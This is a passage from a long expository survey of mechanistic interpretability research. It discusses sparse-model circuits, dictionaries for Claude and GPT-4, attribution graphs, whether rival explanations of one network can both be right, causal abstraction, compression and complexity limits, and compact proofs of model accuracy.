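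The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Near the end of the model, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the current position, where it determines the closing mark.

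Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. This should work badly for long lists. Two open brackets in 100 tokens give an average of 0.02, whereas one in 10 tokens gives 0.1, so a long nested list can look less nested than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the model makes this mistake, as do ordinary models of similar ability. This mistake would have been hard to guess without knowing the mechanism, unlike the trick with Mary and John.

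Each of these explanations took a researcher about a day. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, interpreted them by hand, and understood the third only partly. A circuit for one task also doesn't fully explain the units in it. The main units for counting brackets have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the explanation leaves out most of them.

Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. The team also tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one by training translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the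 change, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, examines each weight separately, without starting from a task. It tested one of Gao and colleagues' models; a pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on simple stories; and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. It reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. This begins to address the problem of connections outside a chosen circuit, but it doesn't explain how thousands of weights combine.

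### Chinchilla's multiple-choice answers

The Chinchilla study that AI Frontiers cites is *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), by Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at DeepMind. The researchers studied how Chinchilla, which has over 500 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, answers multiple-choice questions. They examined only how the model finds the letter that labels the right answer, not how it determines which answer is right.

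The researchers identified a small group of attention heads and layers of neurons that directly affect the choice of letter, including heads that pick out the correct one. When questions used the usual labels, A to D, the researchers could greatly simplify what these heads compute without making the answers worse. The heads seemed to use an answer's position in the list, such as "third item", but this explained only part of what they did when the labels were replaced with random letters.

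In these months of work, the researchers showed that methods developed on GPT-2 can find important components in a much larger model. Explaining those components was harder, and the explanation was least reliable on inputs unlike those they had started from, which is where people would most want to use it.

### Dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4

In 2024, researchers turned from studying single tasks to using sparse autoencoders to catalogue everything in a layer. Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, about 65% of which were never active in a large sample of text. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for a given token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in one middle layer.

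OpenAI built a dictionary with 16 million entries for GPT-4. When the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues got a similar result when they decomposed a small model's weights.

A model with a tenth of the training still writes fluently and recalls many facts, so these dictionaries capture much of what a model needs for ordinary text. They probably miss a disproportionate share of the rarer and more difficult abilities, because those tend to appear late in training. The scores also measure how well a dictionary reconstructs the model's activations, not how well anyone understands its entries. Nobody has checked millions of entries by hand, and a dictionary for one layer doesn't explain how the model computes the features or what later layers do with them.

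### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) tries to add the missing connections. The researchers trained a dictionary with 30 million entries to imitate the layers of neurons in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active entry contributed to later ones and to the next token. They grouped related entries by hand and tested the result by changing those entries in the real model.

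For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Such a test is good evidence that the model uses the step, but not that the graph includes every step.

Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A person needed several hours to understand a graph, even for prompts of a few dozen words. The published examples come from the successful quarter, and "satisfying" is the researchers' own judgement.

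The graphs also include error nodes, which stand for whatever the dictionary did not reproduce. They make the totals add up exactly, but nobody knows what they represent, so a path cannot be traced back past one. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, a version without error nodes, which used only dictionary entries, predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time.

The method also can't explain why an attention head attends to particular earlier tokens, because it takes those attention patterns as given. Gao and colleagues also point out that the connections between entries are too noisy to interpret in general, and researchers need a new graph for every prompt. Anthropic has since made some progress on explaining attention, but the explanations are seldom simple, because a function is often spread across several heads.

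### One token at a time

Nearly all of these explanations cover tasks where the right answer is a single token, such as a name, a letter or a bracket, which makes the answer easy to score. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small's mistakes on the indirect-object task, lists this among its reasons for using that task.

People usually want to explain something longer than a single prediction, such as why a model recommended one treatment over another in a page of advice. A 500-token answer consists of 500 predictions, each depending on the tokens before it. Explaining them one by one, at several hours per graph, would take a person about a year. Small errors also add up. If a simplified version of the model agreed with the original on 99% of tokens, independently each time, it would reproduce all 500 only about 0.7% of the time. Many of the differences would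 be harmless changes of wording, but some would change the substance of the rest of the answer.

Even a full set of graphs might not answer the question. Each graph would explain why one word followed the words before it, but the reason for the recommendation might be spread over many graphs or lie in a plan the model formed early on. Researchers can sometimes find such plans. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming verse, Anthropic found that features for a line's last word were active before the model began the line, and that changing those features changed how the line ended. This explains how one planned word shapes a few others, which is much less than explaining an argument.

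### When every method scores zero

Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, wrote in late 2025 that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests he and his colleagues can think of. His essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, describes two kinds of strict test. One is full causal scrubbing, and the other replaces a model's activations with those someone would predict from the written descriptions of its features, then checks whether the model still works as well.

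Gao gives no figures for particular methods, so it isn't clear how far each one is from passing. Explanations that score zero may still be partly true. When researchers replace activations throughout a model, mistakes in the early layers affect everything after them, so a description that is right most of the time can still leave the model useless. But the zero does mean that the better scores in other studies depend partly on easier tests. For instance, Gao and colleagues' sparse circuits pass an ablation test that uses averages over all the training text, which Gao acknowledges is weaker than causal scrubbing.

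He is optimistic, because a field with unsolved tests can measure its progress. The circuit for Mary and John used 26 whole attention heads with 64 channels each. He says the sparse models do tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while Wang and colleagues studied an existing one.

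### Is size the problem?

These scores measure different things, so they can't be used to find a trend with model size. The 87% for GPT-2 small is a share of its preference for one name over another in sentences from 15 templates. The 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet is a share of the variance in one layer. Researchers also set less demanding goals as the models got larger. ARC calculates the accuracy of its tiny networks from their weights, but nobody has tried to do this for Claude.

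Researchers also chose most of the behaviours because they thought they could explain them. Wang and colleagues picked the indirect-object task partly because a simple rule solves it. Anthropic's figure of a quarter comes closest to a success rate for a large model, but it depends on which prompts the researchers tried.

Size can't be the only thing that makes a network hard to explain. The modular-addition network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues explained almost completely has 512 neurons, more than the number of parameters in the network ARC failed to explain. It was easier because its neurons follow a few regular formulas. A very small network may even be harder to explain than a larger one that performs the same task. ARC's handmade solution for lists of ten numbers uses 22 neurons, while the trained network has only 16, so some of them may have to serve several functions.

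ARC regards fully understanding its tiny networks as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. The tiny networks are a reasonable test of methods, because a method that can't fully explain a network with 432 parameters is unlikely to fully explain one with billions. But a language model might find the second-largest number by a more regular mechanism than a tiny network does, so ARC's failure doesn't prove that larger models can't be explained.

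Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. Checking this would require applying the same strict test to the same behaviour in models of several sizes, and none of the studies above did that for ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues came closest with their sparse models. When they made a model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it predicted text better and its circuits became smaller. But they haven't been able to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits.

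## Can two different explanations of the same network both be right?

Two explanations of a network can both be right if they describe the same mechanism in different words or at different levels of detail. If they predict different results from the same change to the network, at least one is wrong. Conflicting explanations often both pass the usual tests, so an explanation that passes may still be wrong about what the network computes. In networks small enough to search exhaustively, researchers have counted how many explanations pass.

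### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They then looked for explanations of the network using two methods that researchers also use on larger networks.

One way to explain a network is to find a circuit and then work out what its parts do. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 of them made no mistakes. For each of these, they looked for ways to assign every neuron a logic gate, such as "both inputs are on", that matched its firings. They found about 536 ways per circuit on average, or 45,543 explanations in total.

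The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. The researchers tried two algorithms for XOR. For each, they searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps, even when activations from one input replaced those from another. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

Some of these explanations disagree less than the numbers suggest. In the two-neuron "exactly one" network, the neuron h₁ counts the inputs that are on, so it outputs 0, 1 or 2. If a researcher counts it as firing above 0.5, it detects "at least one". If the cut-off is 1.5, it detects "both". Each label fits all the firings at its own cut-off, but neither captures the full count.

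Something similar happened in a second XOR network, for which Méloux and colleagues list all 24 explanations of one circuit. In half of them, one neuron signals "not both" and another signals "neither", and in the other half they swap roles. Each neuron has two possible cut-offs, so it apparently has three levels, like h₁. The explanations conflict partly because every label must be yes or no.

The search for algorithms in this second network also ruled out all but four of 56 logical formulas for XOR. One of the four amounts to "not both, and at least one", another to "not (both or neither)", and the remaining two repeat one of these checks. A person would probably call all four the same idea.

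Disagreements about location are harder to dismiss. Two neurons in the same network each passed as the place where it computes whether any input is on. Someone who wants to monitor or repair that computation needs to know which neuron the network uses, or whether it uses both.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. But the numbers fell when they trained a network on up to four tasks at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. A language model has far more neurons but also far more tasks, so we can't tell from these results how many explanations would fit one. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros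 from ones.

### Dictionaries that disagree

Sparse autoencoder dictionaries also give more than one explanation of the same network. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues found in *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* (2025) that dictionaries of different sizes split features differently. For example, a small dictionary might have one entry for numbers where a larger one has separate entries for years, prices and phone numbers. Both could be right, just as "animal" and "dog" are both right for a spaniel. But the number of concepts someone counts in the model will depend on the size of dictionary they chose.

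Dictionaries of the same size also differ. Training starts from random values, and dictionaries with different starting values share only some of their features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which individual features were unstable but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible.

Suppose two dictionaries each have two entries in the same plane, with one pair rotated 30 degrees from the other. No entry in one dictionary matches an entry in the other, but either pair can rebuild any pattern in the plane. A claim about what one entry means might therefore fail if the starting values changed, even though a claim about the plane would still hold.

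Heap and colleagues (2025) obtained features that looked interpretable from untrained networks with random weights. Such a network hasn't learned any concepts, but its activations still depend on the text it receives. If a word appears often, the dictionary may contain an entry that responds to it, and a person may label that entry sensibly. The label then describes a regularity in the text, not something the network learned. Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network and also got good scores on standard tests. A readable feature is therefore weak evidence about what training produced, unless the same method gives clearly worse results on an untrained network.

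### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a stricter test than readability. A researcher writes down an algorithm, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks whether changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with four inputs in two pairs. The answer should be "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

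- B₁ is true if x₁ and x₂ match.
- B₂ is true if x₃ and x₄ match.
- The answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

In a hand-designed network, B₁ corresponds to two neurons, which compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the first pair match (x₁ = x₂), both neurons output zero; otherwise, one of them fires.

To test this, a researcher runs the network on an input where both pairs match, but replaces the activations of these two neurons with those from an input where the first pair doesn't match. The corresponding swap in the algorithm makes B₁ false and leaves B₂ true, so the answer should change to "no". If the network gives the same answer as the algorithm for all such swaps, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two answers match.

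Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, no set of neurons matched the algorithm's variables directly, but rotating the axes of a layer revealed a match. A method called distributed alignment search finds the rotation automatically by training it to get as many swaps right as possible.

### Any algorithm in any network

If researchers may rotate the axes, they might also want to bend or stretch the space, since a network could store a variable in a curved pattern. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), the researchers prove that with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. The proof has five assumptions:

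- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations exist that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

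The second assumption, that the activations identify the input, is the most important because it lets a mapping assign to them whatever values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After a swap, the researcher has to turn the changed values back into activations. By the third assumption, some activations lead to the answer the algorithm requires, and the mapping can be built to pick them. The network only has to produce the outputs and have different activations for different inputs, because the mapping computes the values of the algorithm's variables.

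Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice. They acknowledge that the mapping in the proof needs perfect information about the inputs and the network, which makes it an extreme case of overfitting. The proof doesn't show that anyone could find such a mapping from limited data.

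They tried to fit an algorithm to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the indirect-object task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order in which the two names appear. With a flexible mapping between the algorithm and the model, it fitted even untrained models perfectly. They could also fit it to the two smallest models, which never learn the task. A model that can't do a task isn't using an algorithm that solves it, so the mapping must have supplied the missing part of the computation.

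Philosophers faced a similar problem earlier, when Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a loose enough definition of running a program, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Many philosophers thought causal requirements would block this argument. The proof by Sutter and colleagues suggests that such requirements don't help much if any mapping is allowed.

### Limits on the mapping

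The most direct reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. When Sutter and colleagues did this with the largest Pythia model, the algorithm fitted poorly at first and improved roughly as the model learned the task. This is the pattern to expect if the model really uses the algorithm, although they say they can't formally justify this intuition. The linear mapping also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the mapping may have learned part of the task.

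Researchers who look only for linear variables may miss anything a network stores in a more complicated way. For example, small networks trained to repeat sequences can use a vector's direction to record which symbol appeared and its length to record the symbol's position. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such nonlinear variable in a large pretrained language model. They count the circle of weekdays as linear because it lies in a plane. The restriction therefore seems to miss little so far, but researchers have mostly used linear tools, which would not find the exceptions.

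This choice between missing real variables and finding false ones is the dilemma in the paper's title. Later work shows that even simple mappings can find false variables, which makes the dilemma worse. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an added neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Elsewhere in the layer, a direction determines whether the verb is "is" or "are".

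Suppose the extra neuron outputs −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". Both words are singular, so both have the value −1 along the verb direction, where a negative value gives "is" and a positive one gives "are". A researcher chooses the diagonal halfway between the neuron's direction and the verb direction, and replaces the position of "man" along it with that of "woman".

| | Gender neuron | Verb direction | Verb |
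|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −3 | −1 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 3 | −1 | is |
| The man's sentence after the swap | 0 | 2 | are |

The swap makes it look as if gender controls whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses gender for this. The diagonal connects a signal that varies with gender to an unrelated direction that changes the verb. The paper reports that distributed alignment search found such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings slightly more flexible than rotations.

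Researchers also have to limit what counts as an intervention. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the task with two pairs that stores whether the first pair match (B₁), but computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It never stores whether the second pair match (B₂), but researchers can calculate this from B₁ and the answer, because the answer is "yes" exactly when B₁ and B₂ are equal. A mapping can therefore make the circuit look as if it checks each pair for a match and then compares the results.

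Changing the stored value for the first pair would expose the difference, because the final answer wouldn't change. But the false account passes this test if researchers may also rewrite the rule that produces the final answer and call this "changing B₁". *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where a network represents each variable.

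### New inputs and shorter explanations

Another reply is to require that an explanation predict correctly on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. It did badly, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. It had done well on new sentences when they could reuse names from training, so the test inputs need to differ from the training inputs in whatever the mapping could have memorised.

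This is the best way to choose between explanations that make different predictions. Zhong and colleagues used it to distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm. But it can't distinguish explanations whose predictions match on every input tried so far, and nobody can try every input to a language model.

Preferring shorter explanations might help with those. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that almost follows the simple algorithm for comparing pairs but treats one pair of different inputs as matching. A more complicated algorithm with an exception for that pair would fit perfectly. They suggest that the simpler one may still explain more, both because it lets us say that the network made a mistake and because simpler algorithms may predict better in general.

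Comparing the lengths of two explanations doesn't always show which to choose, though. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation of their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject a rival explanation. The shortest explanation can also leave out parts that matter, as Wang and colleagues' simplified circuit did.

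A fair comparison should also include the length of the mapping. A one-line algorithm isn't a short explanation if connecting it to the model takes another neural network with eight layers. Researchers who used probes to read concepts from activations had the same difficulty, since a powerful probe can learn the answer by itself. They proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never agreed on one.

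### Accepting several explanations

Researchers could also stop looking for a single explanation. Williams and colleagues, who deny that a network has one true set of parts, point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and molecules without deciding which level is the real one.

Two explanations of a network can both be right if they describe it at different levels. For example, one might describe the network as "comparing two pairs" while the other lists its weights. Two dictionaries can also both be right if they differ only in how finely they divide the same concepts. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour, at the same level and by the same standard, so differences in level or purpose can't account for the disagreement they found.

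They consider two other ways to accept that explanations are not unique. First, perhaps some accounts of a network are related like the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results. Second, researchers could take the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise accepts that neither circuits nor the mappings between them are unique, and uses simplified representations to compare different networks.

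The pragmatic view is reasonable for a limited purpose, such as making a model answer "Rugby" instead of "Soccer", where any direction that reliably has that effect will do. Ruling out dangerous behaviour in unfamiliar situations is harder, because two explanations may both fit every test so far but predict different behaviour in those situations.

### Explicit rules of inference

Hu and colleagues think part of the trouble is that interpretability researchers have no agreed rules for getting from a result to a claim about a mechanism. They propose some, based on mistakes that neuroscientists made first:

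- Ask how much the result depends on the method of measurement.
- Treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis to test.
- Don't assume that a network uses all the information it contains.
- Don't assume that a part has a particular job because changing it affects the output.
- Once the parts have jobs, find out how they depend on one another.
- Check what stays the same in other conditions or in networks trained separately.

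An experiment on mice shows how interventions can distinguish between rival explanations. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of one brain area show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, or the two might support each other. When neuroscientists briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. The two sides were therefore partly redundant, and one could restore the other. Researchers couldn't have learned this by silencing only one side.

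Rules like these would also exclude the false gender feature. A swap along the diagonal shows only that changing this combination of signals changes the verb. If the model used gender to choose the verb, removing the gender signal should change its choices, but switching off the extra neuron has no effect. The test is harder in a real model, because the two signals may share neurons and other parts may compensate for the loss.

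The rules don't set how many tests an explanation has to pass, or how to choose between two explanations that pass them all. They do require researchers to state exactly what they are claiming. The claims "changing this direction changes the verb" and "the model uses gender to choose the verb" need different evidence, and only the first is true in this example.

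## Would a complete explanation be too long to understand, and is a partial one enough?

An explanation can be correct but too long for anyone to read. Sceptics expect any complete explanation of a large network to have this problem, because a short one would have to leave out most of what makes the network perform well. Many interpretability researchers have stopped aiming for completeness, but they disagree about what to aim for instead.

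### The compression argument

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that an explanation short enough to grasp probably can't capture what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while people ideally want an explanation that fits in short-term memory, which would be about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They reason that if so little text could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

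Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, make a similar argument about games. (Kording also worked on the study of the Atari chip.) There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for Go, although writers of instruction books have long tried. Lillicrap and Kording think that however many rules of good play someone has learned, the rest still contain a lot of useful information.

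Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that deal with the everyday world to be even harder to compress than those that play Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that one is red in a famous song. No general principle implies these facts. A few numbers can describe a gas because its atoms are interchangeable, but a description of everyday objects needs separate facts about balloons and boats. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know about 30,000 categories of objects, and suggest that a person may know megabytes about each. At one megabyte each, that would be 30 gigabytes.

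The number of possible games is weak evidence for this argument. In Nim, where players take turns removing objects from heaps, one short calculation gives the best move for any number of heaps of any size. The size of a network is also weak evidence. The network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied used 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113, which a programmer can do in one line. A much smaller program existed, as the compression argument predicts, but training hadn't produced it.

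Lillicrap and Kording have better evidence from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Networks that classify these photographs have millions of weights, and engineers can't easily reduce that number below about 100,000. Someone could read 100,000 weights in 28 hours, at one per second, and still not understand how the network recognises a cat. A much shorter description may therefore be no easier to understand, because length is not the only obstacle.

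A short explanation also doesn't always make a small model possible. "The names are in alphabetical order" explains how to find a number in a phone book, but nobody could replace the phone book with that sentence. Similarly, researchers might explain how a model looks up facts without listing the facts. Lillicrap and Kording, however, want a language in which programmers could write a powerful network without training it, and those programmers would need the facts too.

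### Losing the rare cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that researchers can greatly shorten the description of a model by keeping only its main features, but they object that this loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where many of the risks lie. If an explanation holds for 99.9% of a million requests, it is wrong about 1,000 of them, and these may include the ones that matter most. They also quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warns that people looking for an explanation tend to search for general patterns and may overlook exceptions.

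Whether a short explanation misses a rare failure depends on what causes the failure. Gao and colleagues' account of how a sparse model counts brackets is short, yet it was enough to predict correctly that the model would make mistakes on long lists, because the mistakes came from the mechanism it described. If a model instead has a separate exception for one unusual phrase, nobody could infer the exception from a description of the model's usual behaviour.

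### How long would it take to read?

A person who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 1,500 bytes a minute, so reading a two-terabyte file without a break would take about 2,500 years. A list of labels would be much shorter. Reading ten words for each of the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would take about 2.6 years at the same pace.

But a list of labels doesn't explain how the features interact. There are about 6 × 10¹⁴ pairs among 34 million features, and reading ten words about each pair would take about 44 million years. Describing larger groups too would take far longer. This estimate assumes that every pair needs its own description, which is unlikely because many pairs may never interact and one rule may cover many others.

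The numbers are also much smaller for a single prediction. Fewer than 300 of the features were active on a typical token, so a person could read their labels in 12 minutes. The active features form about 45,000 pairs, which would take 30 hours to read. That is long for one token, but possible for an important prediction. These figures cover only one layer, and a label may be wrong.

### Are there shortcuts to what a network will do?

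Peter Park's argument from computational irreducibility concerns the number of steps in a calculation, not the length of a description. Someone can add the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time, or get 500,500 almost at once from the formula n(n + 1)/2. An irreducible process has no such formula. Astronomers can predict the Earth's position far into the future without working through every day in between, but ecologists often can't do the same for an ecosystem. Park expects advanced AI systems to be more like ecosystems.

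He also cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain, which he thinks failed because brains are irreducible. He quotes the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, who called the attempt to build such a large simulation "radically premature". Dayan's objection is different, because a premature project might succeed once people know more.

Even if a process is irreducible, people may be able to prove things about all its results. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting program will put every list in order, even though nobody can sort a shuffled list without looking at the items. Similarly, if a network were irreducible, people might still be able to prove that it will never do a certain thing, even though nobody could work out each particular output with less effort than running the network.

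Park doesn't show that trained networks are irreducible, and many probably aren't, at least not entirely. Engineers often train a small network to imitate a large one, and where the imitation succeeds, the small network is a shortcut. Running a network once also takes little compute, but nobody can run it on every possible input. A good explanation could help with that even if it didn't make any single prediction faster.

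Remmelt Ellen objected to Park's essay that irreducibility doesn't capture the complexity of an ecosystem. He considers a calculation irreducible if no shorter program gives the same outputs. This differs slightly from Park's meaning, since a short program can take more steps than a long one. Ellen mainly argues that nobody could compute an ecosystem at all. Noise affects its parts, chaotic processes magnify the noise, and new parts form as a result, so nobody could scan it and simulate it faithfully. He thinks the same is true of AI systems interacting with the world.

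This is a good reason to doubt long-range predictions of what an AI system will cause, but not a reason to think that its network can't be explained. Computer hardware suppresses noise so that the same calculation can give the same result each time. Remmelt also accepts that people can predict some long-term outcomes of an ecosystem at a higher level, as Park does.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

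Even if a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made only of ordinary layers of neurons. One problem they studied is finding a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network on one known input.

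They proved that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but the time that known methods need to find one grows explosively with the size of the problem in the worst case. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, even checking a proposal can be very hard. With 100 on-off inputs, for example, there are about 10³⁰ cases.

| What researchers want to find | For one known input | For all possible inputs |
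|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that gives the network's output by itself | NP-complete | Harder still (complete for a class thought to lie above NP) |
| A limited number of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | At least as hard as NP-complete problems |
| A circuit of any size, with one neuron it is known to need | Quick | Unknown |

The difficulty remains even in networks with few layers. Adolfi and colleagues also showed that, under the usual assumptions about such problems, efficient methods can't reliably approximate the smallest circuit. But it is quick to find neurons that fire for one list of inputs and stay quiet for another. This may partly explain why researchers have found many concept detectors but have had more trouble finding the circuits that connect them.

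The last problem in the table is easy. Suppose someone removes a network's neurons one at a time in a fixed order. The output is right at the start and wrong by the end, so at some point removing a single neuron must make it wrong. A program can find such a point among a million neurons in about 20 tests by repeatedly halving the range it searches. The circuit just before that point needs the neuron, but it may also contain thousands of neurons that it doesn't need.

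Adolfi and colleagues think that popular search methods often find circuits of this kind. One such method goes through the components one at a time and removes each one if doing so barely changes the behaviour. If they are right, this would help explain why published circuits contain unnecessary parts and why circuits that work on a test set can fail elsewhere.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show why removing parts one by one can be misleading. In their example, a network computes x₂ by combining six parts with XOR, which is true when an odd number of the parts are true. One part computes x₂, and two others each compute x₁. These three together give the right answer because the two copies of x₁ cancel out. Removing any one of the three makes the answer wrong, so all three look essential. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves the answer correct, so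 the smallest circuit is just the part that computes x₂.

Hadad and colleagues use verification software to find circuits whose output provably stays close to the full network's for every input within a small distance of chosen examples. They report that, in tests on image networks, tiny changes to the input could break circuits found by ordinary sampling. The method's guarantees are much stronger than a test on a list of examples, but don't extend to images unlike the chosen ones. Stricter guarantees about circuit size also require more tests.

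These hardness results are about the worst case. People often solve NP-complete problems in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that software for one well-known NP-complete problem might help find circuits for single inputs. Trained networks may also have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Nobody needs the smallest circuit to understand a network, and a small circuit is only the beginning of an explanation.

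### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Someone who understands why a network works should be able to prove that it works without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measurement. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They then wrote computer-assisted proofs that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value, and compared how much computation each proof needed.

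The models use a simple mechanism in which a single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the four numbers are 21, 20, 3 and 5, then 21 gets about 77% of the attention and 20 gets nearly all the rest. If they are 21, 20, 20 and 20, the share for 21 falls to about 53%, so the model has less room for error.

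The obvious proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. Gross and colleagues found much shorter proofs by using the model's structure. They proved that if a model is right on a certain set of inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related inputs with four. For example, it must be right on 21, 20, 3 and 5 if it is right on the simpler versions that repeat some of these numbers. Shorter proofs used more of what the researchers knew about the attention head.

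| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the details of how the attention head works | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof in the middle row needs about four million times less calculation than trying every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. So there is a large shortcut for these models and this property, contrary to what someone might expect from Park's argument. The last proof is 16 times shorter again, but it guarantees only 70.2% accuracy, although the models were right 99.92% of the time.

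A proof loses accuracy because it has to cover the worst case for whatever the researchers don't understand. Suppose 100 small errors each change a score by 0.01, up or down. If they are random and independent, they usually add up to a change of about 0.1. If nothing is known about how they combine, a proof has to cover the case where they all change the score in the same direction, for a total change of 1.

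Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to simplify further. The head's attention depends on the product of several matrices, and one simple pattern describes that product well. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the possible error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up.

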